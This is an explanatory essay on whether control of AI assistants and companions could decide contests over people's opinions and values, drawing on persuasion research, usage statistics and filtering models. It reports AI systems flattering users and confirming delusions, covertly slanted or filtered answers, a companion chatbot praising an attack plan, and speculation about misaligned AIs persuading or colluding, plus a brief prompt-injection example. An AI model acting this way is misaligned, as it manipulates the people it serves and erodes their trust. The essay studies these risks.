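# Control of people's own AI assistants in contests over influence

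## What the claim says and who controls an AI assistant

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that people consult for information, advice and help with everyday tasks. Companions are related products built mainly for conversation and an ongoing personal relationship. Suppose a tenant asks her assistant whether she should vote for a rent cap on her city's ballot. A landlords' association, a tenants' union and two political parties all care how she votes. Until recently they had to reach her through leaflets, television spots and people at the door, which might be called external messaging. This time she has asked the question herself. One company trained the assistant, another may have given it instructions, and it may draw on web pages written by the groups competing for her vote.

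Some writers on AI expect this kind of influence to settle contests over what people believe and value. The strong form of this claim is that whoever controls the assistants and companions people use every day will largely decide such contests, and that external messaging will count for little. The weak form is that assistants will become a major channel of influence alongside television, friends, schools and campaigns. The two forms differ most in what they imply for a party that controls no assistant, such as the landlords' association. It can still win by advertising if the weak form is right, but mostly can't if the strong form is, because the tenant trusts her assistant more than an advertisement and the assistant filters the advertising she sees.

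Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) gives an early picture of the strong form. Barnes imagined an assistant that is reliably right about daily matters its user can check, so that she comes to rely on it for questions she can't. She lets it summarise the news for her and ends up locked in to the product. Barnes gave this a 30% chance of becoming technically possible early enough to matter, and called the figure made up. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, goes further. It likens AI persuasion to the influence of an adviser with an excellent record who also selects the evidence, rather than to a salesman's pitch. The persuader in the post is an AI system with aims of its own, or aims that someone planted in training, whereas in the claim about control it is a company or a government.

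Companions are relevant because users form relationships with them. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), expected increasingly human-like systems to gain persuasive power by forming lasting ties with their users. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed AI companies themselves among the dangers of powerful AI, partly because some of them have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

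A reader who replied to the forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* held something close to the weak form of the claim. The reader compared AI systems to technical advisers, who often have biases and tend to play up threats from their own field. Such advisers have real influence on politicians, but the reader would not call them extremely persuasive and, with low confidence, expected the same of AI short of superintelligence. Even this limited influence is open to doubt. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) took seriously the prospect of trusted assistants whose biases are sold to the highest bidder. They also allowed that the whole effect might be negligible, because people already persuade about as well as anyone can or because the two sides' efforts cancel out.

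### The layers of control

"Control of an assistant" covers several powers, held by different parties. The first is the developer's power to train the model. Training sets the model's default behaviour, or what it does unless asked for something different, and every product built on the model starts from that behaviour. The tenant can't inspect the training directly. At best, she can read the developer's description of what it was aiming for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one such description, and it covers a question much like hers. When a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up, OpenAI wants the model to set out the case for and against without giving a verdict.

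That still leaves the developer a good deal of discretion. OpenAI wants factual questions answered from the strongest evidence and moral questions answered with a range of views. A tenant who asks whether to vote for a rent cap raises both kinds of question, because the answer depends on whether the cap would shrink the supply of housing and whether it is fair to landlords. A model that treats her question as mainly factual will summarise what economists think, while one that treats it as mainly moral will give an even-handed list of views. Neither reply need contain a false statement, but Jones and Bergen point out that there may be no clear line between honest persuasion and manipulation when facts are used selectively.

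The published descriptions also don't guarantee anything about the model she is using. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the document for behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training can teach a model things nobody intended. Anthropic attaches a similar warning to *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of the values it trains towards. Developers also choose whether to publish these descriptions. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got a newly released Claude model to reproduce a long account of its values that Anthropic had used in training. Anthropic confirmed this and released the full text in January 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

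The next party with control is the operator, a business that builds a product on someone else's model. (OpenAI's documents call these businesses "developers".) The operator writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user usually doesn't see. If the tenant is using the assistant on a property-listings site, the site's owner could tell it to oppose rent caps. OpenAI's rules mostly allow this. In one example in the *Model Spec*, an operator instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI considers "No" followed by an argument the correct reply, and a balanced reply, which would be correct by default, a violation. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the override, and says that some kinds of intentional deception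 break its usage policies.

Its reason for giving operators so much freedom is that businesses that restrict their users too heavily will lose out in an open market. That reasoning seems fair for restrictions people run into, such as a recipe app that won't discuss sport, but it is much weaker for a slant that nobody notices.

A company that runs its own assistant is both developer and operator. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. Outsiders can check this promise only if they can read those messages. According to an article in Lawfare, Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude products, but other laboratories keep theirs private, and prompts can change quickly. Sudden changes in the answers of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, have already made this a public issue.

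The product may also have stored facts about the user, such as the tenant's complaint about her landlord in March or the party she volunteers for. She supplied those facts, and many products let her read and delete saved notes, but the company designed the mechanism that selects which ones feed into a given answer. OpenAI treats memory as a product feature outside the *Model Spec*, though the Spec does cover how the model should use what it knows. A user's history may change a reply's tone and style without anyone asking, but the model should depart from objectivity only when explicitly instructed. So a note about the tenant's party might properly make the answer chattier or more technical, and it should not bias the arguments. She would find it hard to tell whether it had, because she has no other answer to compare it with.

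Outside parties, meaning anyone other than the user, the developer and the operator, can reach the assistant through search results and other tool results. To answer a question about a local ballot, the assistant will probably search the web, and both the union and the association have written pages for it to find. OpenAI's scheme gives this material no authority, so if a web page contains a command to forward the user's private emails, the model should ignore it or ask her about it. But the page's facts and arguments can still go straight into the summary, and a search provider's ranking helps determine which pages the assistant reads. The tenant may see links to the pages the assistant used, but not to the ones it passed over. Outside parties can also pay to appear next to the answer, now that OpenAI has begun selling advertisements in ChatGPT.

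Her own request is the last layer, and the only one she controls and sees in full. The wording matters a lot. "Should I vote for this?" gets the assistant's default response, while "give me the best case against it" gets a one-sided argument, which OpenAI permits because she asked for it. But her instructions rank below the operator's. OpenAI puts its own fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally a set of guidelines that context is enough to override. None of the changes OpenAI listed when it revised the document in August 2026 affects that order. Anthropic's announcement *Claude's new constitution* similarly names Anthropic, operators and end users as the parties Claude should serve.

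The more authority a layer has, the less of it the user can generally see. A developer can slant every product built on its model, while an operator can slant only one product, and a user who dislikes it can switch to another. The strong form of the claim is therefore mostly about developers and whoever can put pressure on them.

### Receiving and accepting

Persuading the tenant takes two steps, and an assistant can affect both. The standard account is in the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). The tenant must first receive a message, which means that it reaches her and registers with her, and then accept it. The chance that the message changes her mind is the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she accepts it once received.

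According to the summary in *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people who engage more with an issue receive more of the messages about it. They resist messages that clash with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Close followers of politics therefore receive nearly all the messages but resist many of them, while people who ignore politics receive few. People in between can be the easiest to persuade.

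An invented example shows how an assistant could affect the first step. If 40 of every 100 tenants read the association's leaflet and it persuades one reader in twenty, the association gets two converts per hundred tenants. If the tenants' assistants then sort their mail and pass on only a quarter of such material (a pass-through of 25%), ten of every 100 tenants read the leaflet. It still persuades one reader in twenty, so the association gets one convert for every two hundred tenants.

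Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that research on AI persuasion almost always ignores the step of getting people's attention. Experimenters recruit people to read a message or talk to a chatbot, then measure whether they changed their minds. A real campaign has to spend heavily to get that attention, but the company behind an assistant that the tenant already opens every morning doesn't have to pay for hers. Experiments that leave out the cost of attention therefore overstate the influence of a campaign's chatbot far more than that of the assistant's company.

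In Zaller's account of how people accept messages, they resist a message when they can tell that it comes from the other side. The leaflet has the association's name on it. A reply slanted by a hidden system prompt has no such label, so a tenant who would have thrown the leaflet away has less to prompt her to resist the reply. This is an inference from Zaller's 1992 model, and it could fail if people come to discount whatever assistants tell them about politics.

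### Purchases, opinions and values

What the tenant might be persuaded of matters as much as how. Her assistant could get her to buy a particular renters' insurance policy, which is a single act that leaves a record. It could get her to tell a pollster that she supports the rent cap, which is an opinion on one public policy. Or, over some years, it could change how much weight she gives to an owner's rights against a neighbour's need for a home. That is a change in her values, which she applies to many questions, including ones that haven't come up yet.

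Changing one of these need not change the others. If the assistant convinces her that rent caps reduce building, she may turn against the cap because of a value she already held, her concern for people who can't find a home. Opinions of this kind can also change easily. Zaller argued that people seldom carry fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead put together an answer when asked, using whatever is uppermost in their minds. An assistant that mentions landlords' costs in the morning could change what she tells the pollster that afternoon without changing anything deeper.

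Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller still defended the core of the model but thought he had overrated the importance of the opinions it explains. Party supporters adopt their leaders' positions and repeat them in surveys, but give them little weight when they vote. Some attitudes that leaders struggle to shape barely show up in polls. Zaller's example is John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although no poll showed so deep a commitment. Barnes similarly distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess to show which group they belong to. Professed beliefs are probably easier to change and matter less, though Barnes suspects that the more people profess a belief, the more of them act on it.

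Most experiments on AI persuasion measure purchases or policy opinions. Chen and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to rate on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Definitions in the field also leave out values. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on testing for these abilities, defines persuasion as getting users to adopt beliefs or take actions. Values are left out largely for practical reasons. A click or a survey answer takes seconds to record, while a change in values might take years to develop and would have to be visible across many separate judgments. The strong form of the claim, however, is about values. Direct evidence for it would have to show people changing their minds in a consistent direction on questions they had never discussed with their assistants.

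## The theoretical argument and the objections to it

The people who first argued for the strong form had almost no evidence of that kind, so they reasoned from what assistants could do. Their argument relies on four properties of assistants: many people spend a lot of time with them, people come to trust them, they learn a great deal about each user, and they can filter what other information reaches her. Newspapers, doctors and search engines each have some of these properties, but an assistant could have all four, which would give the company that controls it more influence than any advertiser or campaign.

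### Reach, trust, knowledge and filtering

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes first notes that short political messages seem to have little effect. Canvassing has little or no effect, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Partners and close friends probably influence people much more, though good data are hard to find. Barnes thinks this is largely because they spend more time with the person. A campaign can't afford to talk to every voter for an hour a week. If AI systems spent that much time with people, they could have a large effect even if they argued no better than a person does.

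Burtell and Woodside cite Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2014, as an early sign that people will spend time talking to an AI. It averaged 23 conversational turns per session in an in-house study, compared with nine for people texting each other. Its designers had optimised it for this measure, so the figure is better evidence of engagement than of influence.

More time with a user would give an assistant little extra influence if the user were as wary of it as of a salesman. Barnes expects evolution to have left few easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate someone, but that protection is weaker once an assistant has earned its user's trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that such trust is reasonable. A politician whose assistant has given good advice for a year would do worse by ignoring it,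 and if he double-checks everything, he will work more slowly than rivals who follow their assistants' advice. The paper suggests that this trust could be enough for the assistant to convince him that a loyal adviser is secretly undermining him, though not that 1+1=3.

Burtell and Woodside describe a more everyday effect of trust. American regulators don't police boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because buyers discount them from an advertiser. Buyers may not discount the same words from their own assistant.

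An assistant also has information about its user. The Center for Humane Technology (2025), an American non-profit, describes a race among AI companies to learn their users' goals, personalities and habits of mind, because an assistant needs this information to be helpful. The same information would help it steer users. In the Center's example, a 22-year-old asks how to impress at her first job interview, and the assistant starts with her clothes. That may be good advice, or the assistant may start there because the company earns more from fashion retailers than from career counsellors. She can't tell which from the answer. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist argue that a system that can answer a person's particular doubts has more influence than a page that is the same for everyone.

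The historian Yuval Noah Harari put more weight on the relationship itself, in a New York Times essay that Picciano (2024) reprinted in *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*. Harari argued that algorithms once competed for attention and will now compete for intimacy, because a close friend can change someone's opinions in a way that mass media can't. One of his examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021. Chail had exchanged 5,280 messages with a Replika companion chatbot that praised his plan to kill the Queen.

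This case fits poorly with an argument about control, because Chail thought of the plan himself, he apparently had mental difficulties beforehand, and Harari gives no sign that anyone at Replika wanted the companion to encourage him. Harari also worries a good deal about bots that pass as human. A campaign or a foreign state could run these without controlling anybody's assistant, so if intimacy is what persuades people, the companies behind assistants are not the only ones who can use it.

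AI assistants come closer to a monopoly on filtering the information their users see. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* predicts that people will let AI decide what deserves their attention. The AI could then leave out whatever contradicts it, or summarise the other side uncharitably. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had raised a similar worry about recommendation feeds and search engines in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, written when the language model GPT-3 was new. He thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news. An assistant that reads the feed on the user's behalf would take over selecting what the user sees.

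Burtell and Woodside warn that if people spend most of their time with persuasive AI systems, their beliefs may come to depend on the very small group who run those systems. But whoever controls an assistant doesn't necessarily control its effects. Barnes points out that training on customers' feedback can produce assistants that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing views, without anyone having planned it. The Center for Humane Technology similarly expects a model that its developer rewards for advertising revenue to learn tactics that no engineer designed. Even a deliberate message can have unintended effects. Burtell and Woodside recall that Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but readers demanded food safety standards instead. The strong form of the argument requires a controller who can steer people toward a chosen outcome.

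### How a weak persuader could win by filtering

A small model shows how much of the argument depends on filtering. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that, with no assistants around, external messages about the rent cap would reach a share rE of a city's tenants and move the opinion of each tenant they reach by an amount aE. The assistant discusses the cap with a share rA of tenants and moves each of them by aA in the opposite direction. Call the pass-through p. The two sides then have this much leverage over the average tenant's opinion:

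Controller of the assistant: rA·aA + (1 − p)·rE·aE

Outside parties: p·rE·aE

The controller's influence includes both the change it causes and the change it prevents. Suppose external campaign messages reach 60% of tenants and move each of them by half a point on an opinion scale, so that rE·aE is 0.3. The assistant also talks to 60% of tenants but is only a fifth as persuasive, moving each by a tenth of a point, so that rA·aA is 0.06.

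| Pass-through (p) | Controller's leverage | Outside parties' leverage | Net movement towards the outside parties' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

If the share of messages that get through, p, falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the outside parties go from having three times the controller's leverage to having a third of it, even though the assistant is no more persuasive. The two sides have equal leverage at p = 0.6, and in general at p = ½ + rA·aA / (2·rE·aE). An assistant that never changed anyone's mind would therefore give its controller equal leverage by blocking half the messages.

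The last column of the table is a reason to use the word "win" cautiously. If every outside party wants the same thing, opinion keeps moving their way until pass-through drops to 0.2. By then, the controller has prevented most of a change that would otherwise have happened.

Real contests usually have outside parties on both sides, and a much lighter filter can decide them. If the 0.3 is split evenly between the landlords' association and the tenants' union, their efforts cancel. But if the assistant passes on everything from the union and only 80% of what the association sends, the union moves opinion by 0.15 and the association by 0.12, a net shift of 0.03 towards the union. Overall pass-through is still 90%, and the assistant hasn't argued for anything. By the formula, this controller has a ninth of the outside parties' leverage, yet its filtering decides an even contest. The closer the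 contest, the less filtering a controller needs to decide it.

The model leaves out a good deal, such as outside parties spending more when their messages stop arriving, or aiming their messages at the assistant itself. More importantly, p is an average over everything that would have moved people, including billboards and arguments with neighbours, which no assistant handles. If only a fifth of external influence travels by routes that an assistant can filter, p can't fall below 0.8, and the outside parties keep 0.24 against the controller's 0.12. To match them, the controller would have to filter routes that carry at least 40% of the influence, and block all of it. The writers above show what would follow if pass-through were low, but none of them estimates how much gets through today.

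### Reflection with a steered adviser

Filtering could matter more for people's values than for a single vote. When a leaflet misleads the tenant, she can think it over later, look up the other side and change her mind back. But if the company that controls her assistant has steered her, and she uses the assistant to think it over, the company also chooses the material she uses to check.

Suppose a user wants to work out how much an owner's rights should count against a neighbour's need for a home. Her AI assistant suggests two cases: a widow who lives on the rent from one flat, and a couple who can't get rid of a violent lodger. She considers them carefully and becomes more sympathetic to owners. Two cases about families who lost their homes might have made her less sympathetic to them. All four cases could be real, and the assistant need not have said anything false. Because she did the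 reasoning herself, she will probably feel surer of the conclusion than if someone had told it to her.

If the assistant misleads her about economics, the error may eventually become apparent, because builders will either put up more flats or not. There is no comparable check on a mistake about values. A reader who commented on Barnes's essay saw this as the largest gap in our defences. Developers can easily ask people whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but nobody has a good account of what makes such an argument correct. Training can therefore make a model more persuasive about ethics with very little to ensure that its arguments are correct. Barnes had moved some way towards this view, suggesting in a note at the top of the essay that the bigger risk may be a world where AI systems are narrowly aligned but people still aren't wise enough to keep persuasion from distorting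 how they reflect.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also works on decision theory and AI safety, has raised the worry about values for years. Kokotajlo opens his essay with Dai's prediction that software will one day produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion, including moral ones, for any audience. Dai thought that nobody could then join a discussion without putting their values at risk. The matter is still open, and Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a June 2026 interview with Dai, discusses whether people must understand how philosophical reasoning works before they can trust AI with questions about the long-run future.

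One possible defence is a second AI system that vets whatever reaches the user. If a persuader can predict that a message will push her towards some view, an equally capable defender can predict it too, and warn her. This should work reasonably well against false claims and threats. Moral arguments are harder because good ones also change people's minds, so the defender has to know which changes to prevent, while the persuader only has to check whether she now agrees. If the persuader is the company behind her assistant, it also controls the system best placed to warn her.

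Influence alone can't be what "corrupt" means here, since people have always reflected with the help of priests, teachers and parents who had views of their own, and no selection of cases is neutral. A more useful test might be whether the tenant would still accept the two cases if she knew how the company selected them. Scale also matters, because the priests and teachers in a city disagree with one another, whereas a popular assistant can present the same slant to a million people, including the friends she might have argued with. The effect may also be hard to reverse, since she will judge her next adviser by the values the last one left her with.

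An honest assistant could equally improve a user's thinking by raising objections she would not otherwise have encountered. Barnes hoped that people would adopt truthful assistants and filters before powerful persuasion arrived, because these tools would then protect them. If powerful persuasion came first, whoever controlled the persuasive systems could take over any effort to certify honest ones.

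### Switching and competition

Users can also switch to another assistant. Schneier and his co-author note that new AI models quickly become a cheap commodity, and that trustworthiness is one of the few ways a company can stand out. Companies that depend on subscriptions especially need to be trusted. If customers discover that an assistant's answers are slanted, the company that owns it should lose money, and fear of that loss should keep most slants small.

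Customers can leave over steering only if they notice it. Burtell and Woodside observe that companies have an economic reason to avoid obvious falsehoods but much less reason to avoid ones nobody will catch. An article missing from a summary is even harder to catch than a falsehood. People also don't always leave when they do notice. Schneier and his co-author complain that paid placements in Google's search results are sometimes indistinguishable from ordinary ones, yet Google has earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001, and a US federal court has ruled it a monopolist. Search may be a poor guide, though, because people might tolerate a paid link for running shoes and still be furious to learn that someone had paid for their assistant's opinion on a ballot.

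An assistant's memory makes it harder for its user to switch to a rival. In the scenario that Barnes treated as most likely, people become tied to their assistants within five years, because the assistants keep track of their information and make other services easier to use. After three years of working for the tenant, an assistant has information about her lease, health and family that a rival would lack. She would have to give that up to escape a slant she only suspects. Being able to take the memory with her would weaken the tie, and a legal duty on the company to be loyal to her might also weaken it.

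A user could keep her assistant and occasionally put a question to another one, which takes almost no effort. That would expose slants that differ between companies. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* expresses doubt about such checks, partly because the second AI must be able to see what the first one said. When two assistants contradict each other, the user may distrust both, side with the one she already prefers, or dismiss the contradiction as an ordinary AI mistake. The post also raises the concern that AI systems with different aims might collude. Companies that compete for customers have good reason to expose one another, so collusion is less of a concern with a commercial slant than with the power-seeking AI in the post.

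Rivals limit a controller's influence even if no users switch companies. Suppose three companies each serve a third of the tenants in the invented city. One filters heavily, with a pass-through of 0.3 for its own users, while the other two let everything through and promote no position of their own. Across the city, the first company's leverage drops from 0.27 to 0.09, and the outside parties keep 0.23. If all three filter in the same direction, the figures return to their original values.

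Assistants could all share the same slant, and comparing them would not reveal it. Schneier and his co-author say that a few large technology firms have come to dominate AI development. Those firms train their models on much the same text and on similar ratings from users, and they answer to the same governments. Barnes imagined Western governments requiring every assistant to pass on official guidance about elections and about which sources to trust.

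This reply preserves the idea that assistants could settle the outcome, but it changes who is in control. If every assistant leans the same way because of the text it learned from, no company chose that lean, and the people who wrote the text have the influence. If a government imposed the lean, the government is in control.

Even if rival efforts cancel out on average, a possibility Jones and Bergen raised, they can still push groups apart. Suppose half the tenants use an assistant that moves them a tenth of a point to the left and half use one that moves them a tenth of a point to the right. The city's average opinion doesn't change, but the gap between the two groups grows by a fifth of a point. One of Barnes's extreme scenarios ends similarly, with isolated groups that each use AI to guard their own ideology and can barely cooperate.

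Efforts must also be about equally strong to cancel out. Kokotajlo expected them to be unequal, because larger movements have more money and data to build better tools. He thought it possible but not probable that the side that was right would win more often if every side had equally good tools, since two decades of the internet hadn't had that effect.

### Friends, media and small effects

Even a trusted assistant may persuade people less than the argument assumes. Burtell and Woodside note that an AI system has no body language and no first-hand experience of what it recommends, such as a restaurant, and that people may distrust new technology or the company behind it. People also often adopt the views of those around them, but it isn't clear that they do the same in a private conversation with a machine. A field experiment that steered people covertly for eight weeks found only a small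 effect.

Barnes was also unsure, and gave a companion with as much sway as an opinionated and fairly charismatic partner the same made-up 30% chance as the assistant. Barnes gave 15% to a more extreme possibility, an AI that people come to trust above all other sources even after a warning that it may lie. Kokotajlo took the danger seriously enough to write about ideological conflict and war, but he expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve alongside them. He still worried because he thought even small changes in how well a society reasons matter.

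Another comment on Barnes's essay is more damaging to the strong form. Its writer agreed that AI persuasion is dangerous but thought that chatbots were not essential to it. AI might make censorship a hundred times cheaper and partisan media twice as effective, which would be bad enough even if nobody ever talked to an assistant. On this view, control of feeds and newsrooms could matter as much as control of assistants. The prediction is a guess with its own invented figures, but the argument from reach, trust, knowledge and filtering does not rule it out.

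Supporters of the strong form can answer that friends and journalists use assistants too. In the forum post's story of the politician and his adviser, the politician hears the same falsehood from his chief of staff, a think tank and his constituents' emails, and all of it traces back in some way to one AI. The tenant's sister may have asked her own assistant about the rent cap before bringing it up at dinner. Some of the influence treated as external in the model would then come from the controller. But reporters and campaigners also influence assistants, and the sister's assistant probably based its answer on pages they wrote. How much the controller gains on balance depends on how often people ask assistants about such things and whether they believe the answers.

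## Usage records and surveys: what people ask assistants and how far they trust them

More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Earlier in the year it had over 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), so roughly one weekly user in eighteen pays. Schneier and his co-author argue that companies that live on subscriptions need their customers' trust. This argument applies directly to paying users, but it applies to everyone else only if all users get the same model. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to surveys mentioned in *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems.

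People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new accounts and found that after six months users sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The rise in messages is better evidence of a habit, because the task figure counts every kind of task a user has ever tried and so can only rise.

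Most of this use is personal. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations up to mid-2025. By the end of that period, about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of the non-work messages and information-seeking 24.4%. Tech Digest reported that information-seeking had grown from 14% to 24% of all conversations within a year. The pattern seems to have held since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance between work and other use as in line with past trends, and in August practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses.

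Some of the personal use is for advice that people might otherwise get from a professional. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that 40 million people ask ChatGPT healthcare questions and that seven in ten of those conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. At those hours, people often have no professional to ask instead.

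Companionship is harder to count. OpenAI sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without wanting information or action. If a lonely user asks for a recipe because she wants to talk to someone, her message would count as asking. These figures also leave out companion apps, where a long relationship matters most.

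### Questions about elections

The premise of reach therefore looks sound for daily life in general but weaker for politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on a random sample of 250,000 US conversations from 21 to 27 September 2026 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product. Anthropic says it has Claude read each conversation and answer a fixed set of questions about it. The last column below converts the shares into yearly numbers for a hypothetical user whose ten conversations a week match the sample average.

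| What the conversation involved | Share | Number in the sample | Per user in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 | 30 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 | 2.7 |
| A request for a voting recommendation | 0.01% | 25 | 0.05 |

The figure of 25 is an upper bound, because 0.01% is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). Even at that rate, only one user in twenty would ask for a voting recommendation in a year, assuming nobody asked twice.

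The number of conversations on a subject is a poor measure of how many people discuss it, because one enthusiast can start dozens, as a reader of the Free Systems analysis objected. A few users might account for most of the 1,275 election conversations, in which case the typical user has none. If the conversations are instead spread evenly, nearly everyone has a couple a year, and whoever controls the assistant could reach far more people. Anthropic's figures are shares of conversations, so they fit either case.

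On Election Day in 2026, about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, ten times the September share for elections, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The rise in 2024 was much smaller. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* gives a share below 0.5% for most of that year and just over 1% in the weeks before the vote, though those figures cover all of Anthropic's products and span weeks rather than a single day. People turn to assistants when they are about to vote, so a controller who wanted to sway an election would have most of its opportunities then.

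Most users wanted facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems found the same in Anthropic's data for April and May, when nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation, over a fifth an analysis or summary, and only 3% advice or a recommendation. The low share of recommendations eases the concern that assistants will tell people whom to vote for, but an assistant could still leave something out when it summarizes where the candidates stand.

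In judicial races and on ballot measures, users asked far more often for help in comparing the choices or for Claude to pick one. The tenant's rent cap is a ballot measure. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, who ran the eight-week field experiment on covert steering, argue in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that engaged people are the hardest to persuade. That seems right for a Senate race, but doubtful for a judicial race, where even a keen party member may never have heard of the candidates and the ballot may not show their party. One reader who commented on the Free Systems analysis argued that because voters ask about things they are unsure of, an answer may affect them more than the same information would if they hadn't asked for it.

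The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who was torn over the mayoral primary and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. She asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Although the voter had set the goal herself, the choice between two candidates she might have accepted came from Claude, and a developer that favoured one of them could have used this to influence her vote.

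### Values in everyday advice

Counting political conversations misses most of the occasions when an assistant could affect someone's values. Suppose the tenant asks whether to lend her brother two months' rent, or whether to take a better-paid job in another city while her mother is ill. A useful answer to either question must weigh loyalty against prudence, but a classifier would file the first under personal finance and the second under careers. If the assistant leaned slightly towards looking after oneself first in hundreds of such answers, it might in time change what she thinks people owe one another, and through that her views on welfare or rent, without mentioning either.

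How often such questions come up depends heavily on what one counts. Free Systems counted conversations that were mainly about politics and public records and found about half a percent, the same share as home furnishing. Anthropic counted conversations that touched on politics, policy or social issues and found 5.75%. The two samples are several months apart, but most of the elevenfold gap probably arises because Anthropic also counted passing mentions. Values nearly always come up in passing, so a list of main subjects will mostly miss them. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* explains that ChatGPT's "practical guidance" category also includes how-to advice. Requests such as how to fix a tap raise few moral questions, so the size of that category doesn't show how often values come up. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built for their experiment, everyday money and work came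 up in 4.5% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

An assistant needs frequent chances to influence someone, but they aren't enough. To change a value, many unrelated answers would have to share the same slant, and the tenant will hear other opinions about lending to her brother, some from people who know him.

### Conversations that may distort beliefs and judgements

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often an assistant puts a user's own judgement at risk, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that users would form false beliefs about reality, hand their moral judgements to the AI, or hand over actions that ought to express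 their values. The researchers refer to the "potential" for distortion because a transcript seldom reveals what a user really values.

On their scale, a user who regularly asks whether she is a good person is at moderate risk of distorted value judgements, and one who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance is at severe risk. The most common severe rating was for risk of distorted beliefs, which applied to 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. Severe ratings for value judgements and for actions were less common, but each applied to more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

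The rates vary a lot by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. This large share of coding also lowers the political shares given earlier. If coding made up the same proportion of conversations in September 2026, and none of those conversations touched on politics, the 5.75% would be nearly 10% of non-coding conversations.

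The worst conversations do not fit the claim about control well. The assistant's most common fault was flattery. It confirmed what users already believed, including elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution, and users usually sought the confirmation and built on it. In these cases the assistant followed the user, but someone trying to control people through it would need it to lead them. Other conversations come closer to what the strong form of the claim requires. In some, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote whole messages that users apparently sent word for word. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic chose which way those judgments went, but a developer could, and these users were already willing to be told what to do.

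Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted a message. They found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They found none for value judgements, but that offers little reassurance. The method depends largely on users noticing a mistake and returning to mention it, and someone whose values have shifted may see nothing to regret.

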